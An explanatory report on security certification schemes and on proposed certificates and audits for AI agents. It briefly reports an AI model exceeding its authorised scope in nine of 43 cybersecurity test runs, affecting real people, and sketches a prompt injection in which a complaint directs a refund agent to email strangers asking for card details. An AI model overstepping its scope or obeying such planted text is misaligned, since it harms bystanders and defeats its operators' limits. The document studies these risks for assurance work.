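The European Union replaced the national schemes with a common one, the EUCC, which it adopted in January 2024 and began to apply in February 2025. The EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", based on how capable an attacker the product must resist. "Substantial" covers the two lowest of the Common Criteria's five grades of vulnerability analysis, and "high" covers the other three. A smart card buyer still has to check the exact grade, because a product can be rated "high" even if it resists only moderately well-equipped attackers.

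### Minor and major changes

A certificate covers one version of a product, so the members of the arrangement also needed a procedure for updates, which they call assurance continuity. The vendor writes an impact analysis report that lists every change since the certified version and explains how each affects the evidence behind the certificate. The certification body then decides whether the changes are minor or major.

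Whether a change is minor or major depends on how it affects that evidence, not on how much code it changes. A new logo on a firewall's login page is minor, but a new way of logging in is major because no evaluator has tested it. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one.

For a minor change, the certification body reviews the report and adds a notice to the certificate, which usually takes weeks. A major change goes back to a laboratory, which can reuse its results for the unchanged parts but has to examine the rest. That usually takes months and leads to a new certificate. The difference gives vendors an incentive to describe a change as minor.

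Most vendors did not do either for long. Kaluvuri and colleagues found that only 22% of certified products were under maintenance, or about 15% excluding smart cards. As Patel points out, this leaves customers to choose between installing a patch and keeping a certified product, as users of OpenSSL's validated module had to in 2007.

Maintenance doesn't always remove the flaw either. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, examined 25 maintenance updates for products found to be vulnerable after certification. One vendor changed the manual so that a vulnerable feature, already off by default, stayed off. Another used an update three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the target of evaluation and gave their reasons in the impact analysis report, which the public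 can't read.

The EUCC offers a faster route for patches. During the original evaluation, the laboratory can also examine how the vendor develops, tests and installs updates. If the process is approved, the vendor may then use it in three situations.

| What the patch changes | What the vendor does | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Only parts outside the target of evaluation | Installs the patch and reports it within five working days | None |
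| Something minor that the vendor described in advance | Installs the patch and sends it to the laboratory within five working days | The certification body updates it |
| A confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Sends the patch to the laboratory within five working days, and may install it during the re-evaluation | Depends on the re-evaluation |

Under the third row, a customer can get an urgent fix before the paperwork is finished. This resembles the change plans that the FDA approves for medical AI. If a flaw is less serious but fixing it requires a major change, the vendor must still follow the ordinary process.

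The EUCC also requires vendors to analyse reported vulnerabilities after certification and tell the certification body when one probably affects the certified product. The body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the vendor doesn't fix the problem.

A product may need re-evaluation even if its maker changes nothing, because attackers get better. The German and Dutch schemes ask for the oldest certificate in a chain of components, such as the chip under a passport application, to be re-evaluated every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues checked the ages of the certificates that newly certified smart cards relied on. About 1% of the Dutch cases exceeded the 18-month limit, compared with 23% of the German ones. Some re-evaluations may have gone unpublished, but the difference is too large for two schemes that apply the same rule.

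### Three flaws in highly certified chips

In October 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a code library used in Infineon chips certified at EAL5+. The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key pair depends on two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can work them out from the public key can calculate the private key. Infineon's library saved time by choosing primes with a special form. Each was a multiple of a large fixed number plus the remainder left when a power of 65,537 was divided by that number. This left far fewer possible primes than a random choice would.

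The researchers could recognise a vulnerable public key almost instantly. They estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 100 years on a single processor core, but an attacker could divide the work among thousands of rented machines. The attack did not require physical access to the card. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the flaw, and in November 2017 it suspended their digital certificates until cardholders updated them.

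Certification records should have helped Estonia find out sooner that its cards were affected. An Austrian provider warned EU members on 20 June, but the Estonian government did not learn this until early September. The warning named two products from another company and mentioned a weakness in a code library. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library. Janovsky and colleagues later retraced the links and found that spotting the connection took an expert, even with their software.

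TPM-Fail (2019) described attacks on trusted platform modules, which store a computer's most important keys. One of the vulnerable modules was an STMicroelectronics chip certified at EAL4+ and validated under FIPS 140-2. The time the chip took to produce a digital signature varied slightly with a secret number used in the calculation. By timing many signatures, the researchers recovered a private key that was never supposed to leave the chip. In a separate attack on Intel's firmware, they recovered a key over a network in about five hours.

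The researchers named one affected Common Criteria certificate. Janovsky and colleagues later found six whose firmware versions matched the vulnerable ones. A buyer who looked up a certificate the researchers had not named could have concluded that the chip was safe.

EUCLEAK came from a similar mistake. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of France's NinjaLab showed that another part of Infineon's library took a varying amount of time to process a secret number during a signature. He measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions, recovered the number and calculated the private key, which an attacker could use to make a working copy of the device. He demonstrated the attack mainly on a YubiKey 5, the successor to the login devices whose FIPS version had failed in 2019. Yubico had already moved new devices to its own library, but the old ones stayed vulnerable.

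The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the two highest grades of attack resistance. That is the most damaging fact in this record, because those evaluations were supposed to include this sort of measurement. But they probably involved fewer than 80 independent attempts to break the same code, and possibly far fewer. Vendors of related chips can reuse earlier results, and a company that builds on a certified component mainly has to show that it uses the component as instructed.

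Reuse also spreads flaws. Janovsky and colleagues found that 77 other certified products relied, directly or through another component, on one Infineon chip that contained the ROCA library. In November 2023, the ten most widely used certified products, all chips, supported 23% of all smart cards with valid certificates. To estimate how far a serious flaw might spread, the researchers labelled 245 links between products by hand and found that in 69% the later product used the earlier one as a whole.

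A sound component can fail too if its buyer misuses it. A flaw called Minerva, published around the same time as TPM-Fail, affected a certified smart card built on a certified cryptographic library. The library offered secure functions and faster ones that lacked protection against some physical measurements. The card's designers had probably chosen the faster ones, even though the library's documentation disclosed the lack of protection.

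### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

The sec-certs project at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic has made the largest attempt to measure whether certified products fail less often than others, which individual failures don't show. Two of its members, Petr Svenda and Vashek Matyas, had helped discover ROCA.

For the 2023 study, the project downloaded the public documents for 5,356 current and former Common Criteria certificates. Software extracted the product names and versions and compared them with the US government's National Vulnerability Database. A product counted as matching a database entry if both had the same maker, the same main version number and similar enough names. Two researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates with matches and judged 89% of the matches correct.

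The software found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. This isn't a failure rate, because the researchers could link only 684 certificates to any entry in the database's catalogue of products. More than half of those 684 had a known vulnerability, but that figure is also unreliable, since a product often enters the catalogue because somebody has reported a flaw in it. The true rate could be almost anywhere between the two.

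About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. The rest were already public, though the vendor may have fixed them in the version the laboratory evaluated. The most common types, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it, were much the same as in open-source software. Certification didn't remove the usual programming mistakes from these products.

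A product's EAL had almost no relationship with its number of vulnerabilities. The correlation was −0.02, where −1 would mean that a higher level always went with fewer vulnerabilities and 0 would mean no relationship. For the average severity of the vulnerabilities, the correlation was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have less serious flaws, though with many exceptions. The researchers call such relationships strong, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rankings.

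Some individual requirements correlated slightly more strongly with severity than the overall level did. The correlation was −0.34 for the rigour of the vulnerability analysis and −0.33 for the coverage of the vendor's tests. A buyer could reasonably give those two more weight than the EAL. But they might not be the cause of the lower severity, since products certified at high levels also tend to be simpler and to do different jobs.

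The study excluded smart cards from this part of its analysis because their makers seldom report flaws to the public database, and the researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the entire category, one of them ROCA. So the best statistical evidence about high levels leaves out the products that use those levels most. The study also treats a whole product as certified, although the certificate may cover only some of it. And it has no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it can't show whether certified products fail less.

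Kaluvuri and colleagues had earlier made a smaller comparison by hand. Among databases certified at around EAL4, 25% of those under maintenance had a known vulnerability, compared with 85% of those that weren't. This difference is weaker evidence for maintenance than it seems, because the category contained few products, the researchers didn't check whether the flaws affected the certified configuration, and the vendors that paid for maintenance may have been more careful anyway.

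Vendors can also improve their record by claiming less. Janovsky and colleagues saw cases in 2024 in which a vendor responded to a vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covered. They also describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network. Most buyers would worry about that attack, but a vendor could still exclude it by assumption twenty years after the Windows 2000 evaluation.

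### 121 problems in the argument

Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, asked whether a product that passed every requirement would thereby be secure. They wrote the standard out as an argument. The top level was the claim a buyer wants to make, that the product correctly implements enough protection to minimise the risk. The standard's stated objectives came below that, and the documents and test results it requires were at the bottom. Graydon then looked for steps that didn't follow.

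He found 173 possible problems. After comparing them with the original text, he discarded 52 that came from his own reconstruction and kept 121. Of those, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, and 28 concerned a misleading or inadequate explanation of what the evidence was for. Most of the other 33 involved vague wording.

Some of the gaps are surprising in a standard about evidence. The standard doesn't require vendors to measure how much of the code their tests run, although the aviation standard of the time required tests to reach every statement even in less critical software. It requires the source code at EAL4 and above but doesn't fully establish that the vendor built the finished product from it. At EAL3 to EAL5, the vendor must show that all the interfaces to the security functions "have been tested", but the standard doesn't define "tested". The companion manual accepts a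 table that links each interface to some test.

The vendor has to explain why the chosen level of evidence is appropriate, but the manual requires only that the explanation not obviously contradict the rest of the security target. A buyer might think the laboratory had judged EAL2 sufficient for the product's intended use, when it had only checked that the vendor gave a reason.

The number 121 shouldn't be taken as a score, because a single analyst made the list, he wasn't a security specialist, and he deliberately assessed the standard without its companion manual, which resolves some of the ambiguities. An experienced evaluator might also do more than the standard requires. The individual examples are harder to dismiss, and the US profiles address only some of them. A prescribed test defines what "tested" means for a cipher suite, but it doesn't show how much of the router's code has run.

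### The case for certification

Defenders of the schemes can reply that the public sees only the failures. Evaluators at the higher levels attack real samples with probes and lasers and find weaknesses, which the makers fix privately before release. Nobody outside the schemes can count these fixes, but the schemes could strengthen their case by publishing totals without naming the products.

Certification can also change how companies build a product. Janovsky and colleagues note that some certified products have safeguards that their uncertified counterparts lack. This is consistent with the weak association between higher levels and less severe flaws.

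Some of the best evidence comes from the attackers. In 2021 researchers extracted a key from Google's Titan, another login device, which contained a chip from the manufacturer NXP. They wrote that attacking such a protected chip without knowing how it works inside is usually very hard. They first practised on a related smart card that gave them more control, and they used certification reports to find suitable cards. For EUCLEAK, Roche had to open the device and needed about $11,000 worth of equipment and a great deal of expertise. An ordinary thief who finds a YubiKey can't do that, and NinjaLab advised that using an affected key was still safer than using none.

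A smart card certificate is therefore better understood as a claim about how difficult an attack would be than as a promise that no attack exists. By that standard, EUCLEAK was a serious failure of the evaluations but only a moderate danger to most owners. ROCA is much harder to defend on this basis, because an attacker needed only a public key to start.

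## 2025 to 2026: the first levels and certificates for AI agents

The Orange Book tied a computer's class to the levels of secret material it could hold at the same time. Later schemes mostly left owners to decide what a certified product should be allowed to do. In 2025, Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed a certificate for AI agents that would, like the Orange Book's classes, state what the certified system was allowed to do. A company launched a different kind of certificate for agents the same year, and two more proposals followed in 2026.

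### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their levels by what the user does while the agent works.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | Control the user must have | Example from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both do tasks | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over | OpenAI's Operator |
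| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice and preferences | The user can give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | The user can approve, reject and set the conditions for asking | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

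To show that autonomy doesn't depend on skill, "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" describes one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request. The user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. At L1 the user decides what to look for, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports. At L2 the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and does the data analysis. At L3 the user can comment on the work but has to ask the agent to change it. At L4 the agent works until it needs a password or a decision from the user, and at L5 it delivers the report without the user's input.

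L3 and L4 are hard to tell apart. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Two certifiers could easily disagree about an agent that does both.

The levels also combine whether the agent asks for approval with whether the user can step in. Many experienced Claude Code users in Anthropic's study had turned off approvals, but they interrupted the agent more often than newcomers did. An agent used this way never asks for approval, which suggests L5, but L5 rules out a user who can stop and redirect the agent at any time.

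The refund agent that pays up to $200 on its own and asks about anything larger fits L4, because a user at that level can set the conditions for approval in advance. An agent with a $20,000 limit also fits L4, even though the shop could lose 100 times as much on each refund paid without approval.

A certifier would also have to decide who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the shop, that is the customer, not the employee who approves large refunds. The user can even be another AI, so two agents could work together at L2, in constant discussion, without any person seeing it. That definition is reasonable for designing a system of several agents, but the shop needs to know when one of its staff will look at a refund.

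### The autonomy case

A developer who wanted a certificate would give the certifier a working agent, deployed privately for testing, and an autonomy case. The idea comes from safety cases. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. An autonomy case is an argument that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher.

The refund agent's developer might claim L4 and break the claim into parts. One part would be that no refund above $200 goes out without approval. The argument could be that the payment tool itself rejects such refunds unless staff have approved them, and the evidence could be the tool's code and a record of attempts to bypass it. The case would also state its scope, such as one version of the agent connected to one payment system.

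The certifier would then run its own private tests. If the agent met the objectives in the autonomy case, the developer would get the certificate. Otherwise the certifier would explain the problem and ask for a revised agent or case. As with the Common Criteria, outsiders might never learn of a failure. Feng and colleagues suggest that the certifier could be a company, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models. They don't propose a fee or say who would pay it.

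The certificate would be stored with the agent's other data so that developers and other agents could read it. Someone combining several agents could then see that a team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, or that a team of L5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it. Evaluators could also use the level to decide what to examine most closely, such as an L5 agent's long-term planning or how an L3 agent decides when to ask for advice.

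"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" warns against treating the level as a measure of risk. Some AI companies' safety policies set thresholds according to what a model can do alone, such as earning money. But an agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click. For the same reason, an L4 certificate offers limited assurance, since the approval step protects the shop only if the approver reads the requests. The paper lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at that level.

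The certificate would cover one set of technical specifications in one environment. It could become invalid if the developer changed the model, the prompts or the tools, or moved the agent to a new environment. For example, a new tool for editing a database creates new situations where the agent should ask. The developer would then repeat the procedure with an updated case, and the certifier could move faster if the changes were minor. The proposal doesn't define "minor", and the same word has left Common Criteria vendors some room to argue about which changes qualify.

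### Rating an agent by the help it needs

A certifier needs a way to determine an agent's level. Most benchmarks measure whether an agent completes its tasks, which Feng and colleagues rightly consider a poor guide to autonomy. They sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which a standby user, a person or another AI, can help the agent.

1. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark, T.
2. The agent attempts the tasks without help. If it scores at least T, its level is L5.
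3. If it falls short, it tries again while the user gives help typical of L4, such as approving or rejecting actions.
4. If it still falls short, the user adds help typical of L3, such as advice, and continues down the levels until the agent reaches T.
5. The evaluator examines the record of the user's involvement in the successful round and assigns the level that fits it.

An L1 rating could take five rounds. To save money, the evaluator can start at the level that seems likely and then give more or less help.

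Suppose the refund agent never asks for help and isn't very good. The test has 100 complaints, and the pass mark is 90. Working alone, the agent handles 70 correctly, pays 15 false claims and turns down 15 valid ones. In the next round, the user checks every payment and blocks the false ones, which raises the score to 85. Blocking payments doesn't help customers the agent wrongly turned down, so in the third round the user also explains the shop's returns policy. The score rises to 93, and the agent appears to be at L3, the level for agents that consult their users.

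In the shop, this agent would keep paying false claims without consulting anyone, which is close to L5. Because an autonomy certificate states a maximum, a rating that is too low is the dangerous error. The rating also depends on the pass mark. If the evaluator had set it at 70, the same agent would have passed the first round and received L5. A developer who wanted a reassuringly low level could get one by choosing harder tasks.

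The difficulty comes from treating two aims as one. The evaluation is meant to measure how much involvement the agent requests, but its steps find the least involvement the agent needs to pass. The two amounts are the same for an agent that asks whenever it needs help, but differ for one that doesn't notice its own mistakes. Telling the standby user to respond only to requests wouldn't solve this, because the refund agent would make no requests, its score would stay at 70, and the evaluation would end without a rating.

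The procedure can also rate an agent too high. A skilled agent that normally consults its user, but carries on if nobody answers, might pass the first round and receive L5. That rating is hard to reconcile with the paper's main argument that a capable agent can have little autonomy.

Reviewing the interaction logs could correct the refund agent's rating, but only if the logs show who started each exchange. They would then show many interventions by the user and no requests by the agent, so a reviewer could see that only the user had shown L3 behaviour. The last step allows this, since the evaluator compares the logs with the characteristics of each level. But the procedure asks users to record only the nature of their involvement, and a human user may do so in a diary. The reviewer would also need a record of the agent's actions, to check whether an approval came before each payment. The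 rule for assigning levels would also have to change, to count the agent's requests rather than the help it happened to need.

Even good logs cover only the situations in the test. If none of the 100 complaints involved more than $200, the logs would contain no evidence about the $200 limit. A more direct test would be to submit valid claims for $201, refuse approval and see whether the agent pays anyway. Feng and colleagues regard inspection of the agent's code as only a preliminary check, because code doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact. That is fair for telling L2 from L3, but for a spending limit, the code that enforces it is probably better evidence than any number of conversations.

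The paper describes these as early ideas. A certifier could replace the assisted evaluation and still base the certificate on the five levels and the autonomy case.

### AIUC-1, the certificate now on sale

Companies can already buy a certificate called AIUC-1 for their agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched the standard in 2025 and owns it. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally and had asked for comments on its draft advice about AI. The response reproduces the full list of requirements from the standard's 15 July release.

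The list has 51 requirements in force, in six areas. Fifteen cover accountability, such as having a plan for security breaches, and twelve cover safety, such as preventing harmful outputs. The rest cover security (ten), data and privacy (eight), reliability (four), and misuse that could harm society (two). Some are optional, so a certified vendor may not have met all 51.

An outside auditor accredited by AIUC assesses the vendor's controls, the policies and technical safeguards meant to keep the agent within set limits. AIUC tests the agent, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. The audit takes place once a year, with new technical tests every quarter.

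Six of the requirements call for testing by outsiders. The testers try to manipulate the agent with hostile messages, and they look for harmful answers, invented facts and answers on subjects outside the agent's job. They also test risks that customers have named. The sixth requirement covers tool calls, the requests through which an agent acts. Testers check whether they can get the agent to do something unauthorised or reach restricted data.

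AIUC illustrates the last of these with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor would show how it had configured the payment tool, what transaction limits applied and what records it kept. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. The online shop would want this evidence about its $200 limit, and a demonstration would not provide all of it.

But AIUC-1 doesn't assign an autonomy level. In the refund example, human approval for sensitive actions is a "supplemental control" that the vendor may select. The requirements to flag high-risk outputs for human review and to let people intervene in real time are also optional. An agent that asked before every refund and an agent that never asked could both qualify if each stayed within the authority its vendor had defined. In this respect, AIUC-1 is like a Common Criteria evaluation against a security target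 that the vendor wrote.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its agents to submit, with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, model version and tools the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

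He also warns that vendors can meet the requirements on safety and on harm to society with documents alone. His warning about harm to society matches the wording of the July 2026 release, under which vendors must "implement or document" safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The warning seems too broad for safety, since three of the twelve safety requirements call for outside testing at least every three months.

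Unlike the older schemes, AIUC-1 is also revised every quarter. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says the updates are meant to keep up with new AI capabilities, research and incidents. In early 2026, for example, AIUC merged the requirement to document approvals of system changes into the one on accountability. Frequent revision should let the standard respond quickly to a new kind of attack. But two vendors certified a year apart may have met different requirements, so a buyer has to check which release each was certified against.

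The first accredited auditor was Schellman, an accounting firm that specialises in IT compliance. It credits the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE with helping to develop the standard. BSI, the British standards body, offers the controls audit too.

The known certificate holders include companies in the auditing business. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for audit and advisory firms, announced its certificate in May, and Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* records it publicly. KPMG says its US firm is the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified AI capability. Fieldguide's software also supports AIUC-1 audits, so a certified agent may help auditors certify other agents. These two well-known holders show that companies are buying the certificate, but not how many have bought it or whether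 certified agents cause fewer losses.

Sellers of the certification claim more for it than AIUC, the standard's owner, does. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* promises to help companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety, and that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a bank has configured an agent properly. A shop should rely on AIUC's more modest description.

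AIUC also recommended that banks write an "operating envelope" for each important use of AI, listing the system's permitted tasks and tools, its limits and its approval requirements. This document would be much closer to an autonomy certificate than AIUC-1 is, but the bank would write it for its own use.

### Grading the audit of a company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage, proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels grade how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company justifies, much as EALs do for a product evaluation. The costs and dates in the table are the paper's rough estimates, and the later dates assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

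| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, plus a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Parts of the system's workings, internal records and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
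| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditors have to trust the company. At AAL-1 they take most of its statements at face value. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 they repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether it followed its rules before releasing the model. At AAL-4 they assume that the company may be trying to cheat. Brundage and his co-authors think AAL-4 could eventually be necessary for checking an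 agreement between the United States and China. For now they recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI companies in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

An AAL measures how confident auditors are in their findings, so a company could get a high AAL after auditors spent years inside it and concluded that its safeguards were poor. The paper acknowledges this but mostly gives examples of favourable findings, on the expectation that companies will fix problems before the auditors publish.

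Auditors also examine more at higher AALs, from a single system at AAL-1 to the whole company at AAL-3. An AAL-1 audit and an AAL-3 audit therefore differ in subject as well as in the amount of evidence. The Common Criteria separate the two, defining scope in the security target and thoroughness in the EAL.

The wider scope is justified because a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. The paper describes several ways this can happen. Auditors may examine a well-behaved public product and miss a riskier internal one. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions.

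That last problem limits what an AAL can do for the online shop. Even an excellent audit of the model's developer wouldn't reveal whether the refund agent's vendor had connected the payment tool properly.

### Autonomy as one part of an agent's authority

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a more detailed treatment of permission than the five levels. It describes an agent's authority as a list of eleven components, including the actions the agent may take, its autonomy level, the resources it may use, the value of its transactions, its right to delegate work, the approvals it needs and the date its authority ends.

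These components can still depend on each other when they are separated. For example, a trading agent's maximum order might be lower when it works alone than when a person confirms each trade. But separating them lets an owner change one without rewriting the rest. After a bad test result, the owner could stop the agent from trading on its own but still let it analyse the market and recommend trades.

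Shajari counts one set of permissions as wider than another only if it is at least as permissive in every component and more permissive in at least one. Suppose that one refund agent may pay up to $200 without approval, while another may pay up to $5,000 but only with approval. Neither has the wider authority, since each may do something that the other may not. A scheme with a single ladder of levels still has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

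The design also recalculates authority while the agent works. The owner first sets a ceiling. The system then considers the evidence that supports trusting the agent, and an item of evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable. A test of a trading agent in calm markets may be perfectly genuine and up to date, and therefore valid, but it stops being applicable when the market becomes turbulent. In Shajari's notation, the authority in force is

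A_eff = F(A, X, E*, C, P), with A_eff ⪯ A.

A is the owner's ceiling, X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, E* is the evidence that passes both tests, C is the set of claims that this evidence supports, and P is the applicable policy. The second expression means the result can never exceed the ceiling. If turbulence removes the evidence for letting the agent trade on its own, the agent can lose that permission even though nobody has changed its model or tools.

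Each change in authority gets a new number, so the agent can't act on an old permission. Suppose the system approves an order under number 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the number becomes 42. The checkpoint in front of the broker then rejects the order, and the agent has to apply again under the new limit.

Shajari tested the design using a trading prototype and a simulated broker. In the tests, the prototype reduced and restored the agent's authority as the evidence changed, and it rejected out-of-date orders before they reached the broker. This shows that the mechanism can work in one program, but not that it prevents harm with real money or in other fields, and Shajari doesn't claim that it does. The system also can't respond to changes it doesn't detect.

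This design automatically keeps adjusting what the agent may do, much as a manager would, and no third party issues a certificate. A certifier could still borrow its separation of autonomy from permitted actions, and write on a certificate that an agent may refund up to $200 alone and up to $5,000 with approval.

### What each scheme grades

| Scheme | What it grades | Subject | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
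| Autonomy certificate, Feng and colleagues | Permission, on five levels | One agent in one environment | Proposal |
| Assisted evaluation, Feng and colleagues | The help an agent needs to reach a pass mark, which the authors convert into an autonomy level | One agent on a set of test tasks | Sketch of a method |
| AIUC-1, AIUC | No levels; a vendor either meets the applicable requirements for controls and tested behaviour or doesn't | An agent system that the vendor selects | On sale |
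| AI Assurance Levels, *Frontier AI Auditing* | Evidence, on four levels | An audit of an AI company | Early pilots of AAL-1 by January 2026 |
| Continuous authorization, Shajari | Permission, in eleven components, one of which is the autonomy level | One agent while it runs | Prototype with simulated trading |

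## Do the lessons about levels and testing carry over?

None of the schemes for AI agents records permission, evidence and harm in one document. The Common Criteria put a product's claims and assumptions together in one document, the security target, but many buyers saw only the level. Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4 on the assumption that nobody on its network was hostile, which buyers couldn't have known from the level alone.

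### A sample certificate for the refund agent

An "L4" label on a refund agent would be just as easy to misread. The shop would learn that the agent asks before some actions, but not which ones, how much money is at risk or whether anyone tested the agent against fraudsters.

The table below shows an invented certificate that fills these gaps. It uses the autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues and a made-up assurance scale. At assurance level 1 the laboratory reads the vendor's documents, at level 2 it also runs tests, and at level 3 it also inspects the code and spends two weeks attacking the product. The shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day and normally pays about $30,000 a day without approval, so it sets a daily cap of $40,000.

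| Item | As certified | After the vendor adds an email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Version 3.2, with one named model and one payment system | A version that no laboratory has examined |
| Autonomy level | L4; staff approve any refund above $200 | L4 for refunds; no rule yet for emails |
| Assurance level | 3 for the refund limits, 2 for the choice of which claims to pay | None for emails; the old results stand only if the laboratory confirms that the new tool doesn't affect them |
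| Harm class | Money only, up to $40,000 a day | Also fraud against anyone with an email address, with no fixed maximum |
| Tools | Read complaints, look up the customer's own orders, reply on the shop's website, refund the card used for the order | The same, plus sending email to any address |
| Spending limit | $200 per refund and $40,000 a day without approval | Unchanged |
| Hostile input | Assumed from customers, but not from staff | Assumed, but untested for emails |

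If the agent has the email tool, a fraudster could write a complaint that tells it to use the shop's address to email a list of strangers and ask for their card details. Sending an email costs the shop nothing, so the spending limit doesn't apply. Both versions of the agent ask before making large refunds, so a buyer who compared only their autonomy levels would see no difference.

In Feng and colleagues' terms, the email tool gives the refund agent more "agency" (the capacity to carry out intended actions) but does not change its autonomy level.

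The certificate also has to describe the limits on what each tool can do. If the new tool could send only a fixed message, "Your refund is on its way", to the address on the order, the harm class would hardly change. Listing the tool only as "email" would not distinguish between the two versions.

A sceptic could reply that this certificate is a short security target, and that buyers ignored the long ones. This is a serious problem, since third-party certification exists largely because buyers can't judge such details themselves, but a purchasing rule can spare them some of the reading. A bank could require that any agent that reads messages from the public be certified on the assumption that its input may be hostile, and software could check that item automatically. A small shop has nobody to write such a rule, so its payment company or insurer would probably have to. Seven items that a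 rule can refer to are still better than one number that leaves out the assumption most likely to matter.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

Known-answer tests, the clearest part of FIPS 140, don't transfer to the model inside an agent. A correct hash function always returns the same fingerprint for a given input, so each test needs to run only once. An AI model can respond to the same complaint differently on two occasions, and several responses may be acceptable.

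The same test can give different results from one run to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. If each run had the same chance of going wrong, a tester who stopped after three runs would have had about an even chance of missing the problem.

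A certifier can deal with variation by running many trials and calculating a bound. If an agent fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million actions |
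|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 clean trials, and the agent could still fail 100 times in a million actions. The shop would take almost three years to receive a million requests, so 100 failures would be one every ten days. At $200 each, they would cost $20,000, which a shop of that size could probably accept. But 100 wrongly cancelled prescriptions would probably be too many for a pharmacy, so the number of trials a certifier needs depends on the harm class.

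Somebody also has to decide whether each trial was a failure. At two minutes per trial, one person would need 1,000 hours to check 30,000 of them. Another AI model could do it faster, but if that model missed half the failures, the bound on the failure rate would double to 6/n.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the laboratory writes 300 complaints and runs each one 100 times. If the agent's mistakes depend entirely on the wording of the complaint, the 30,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100.

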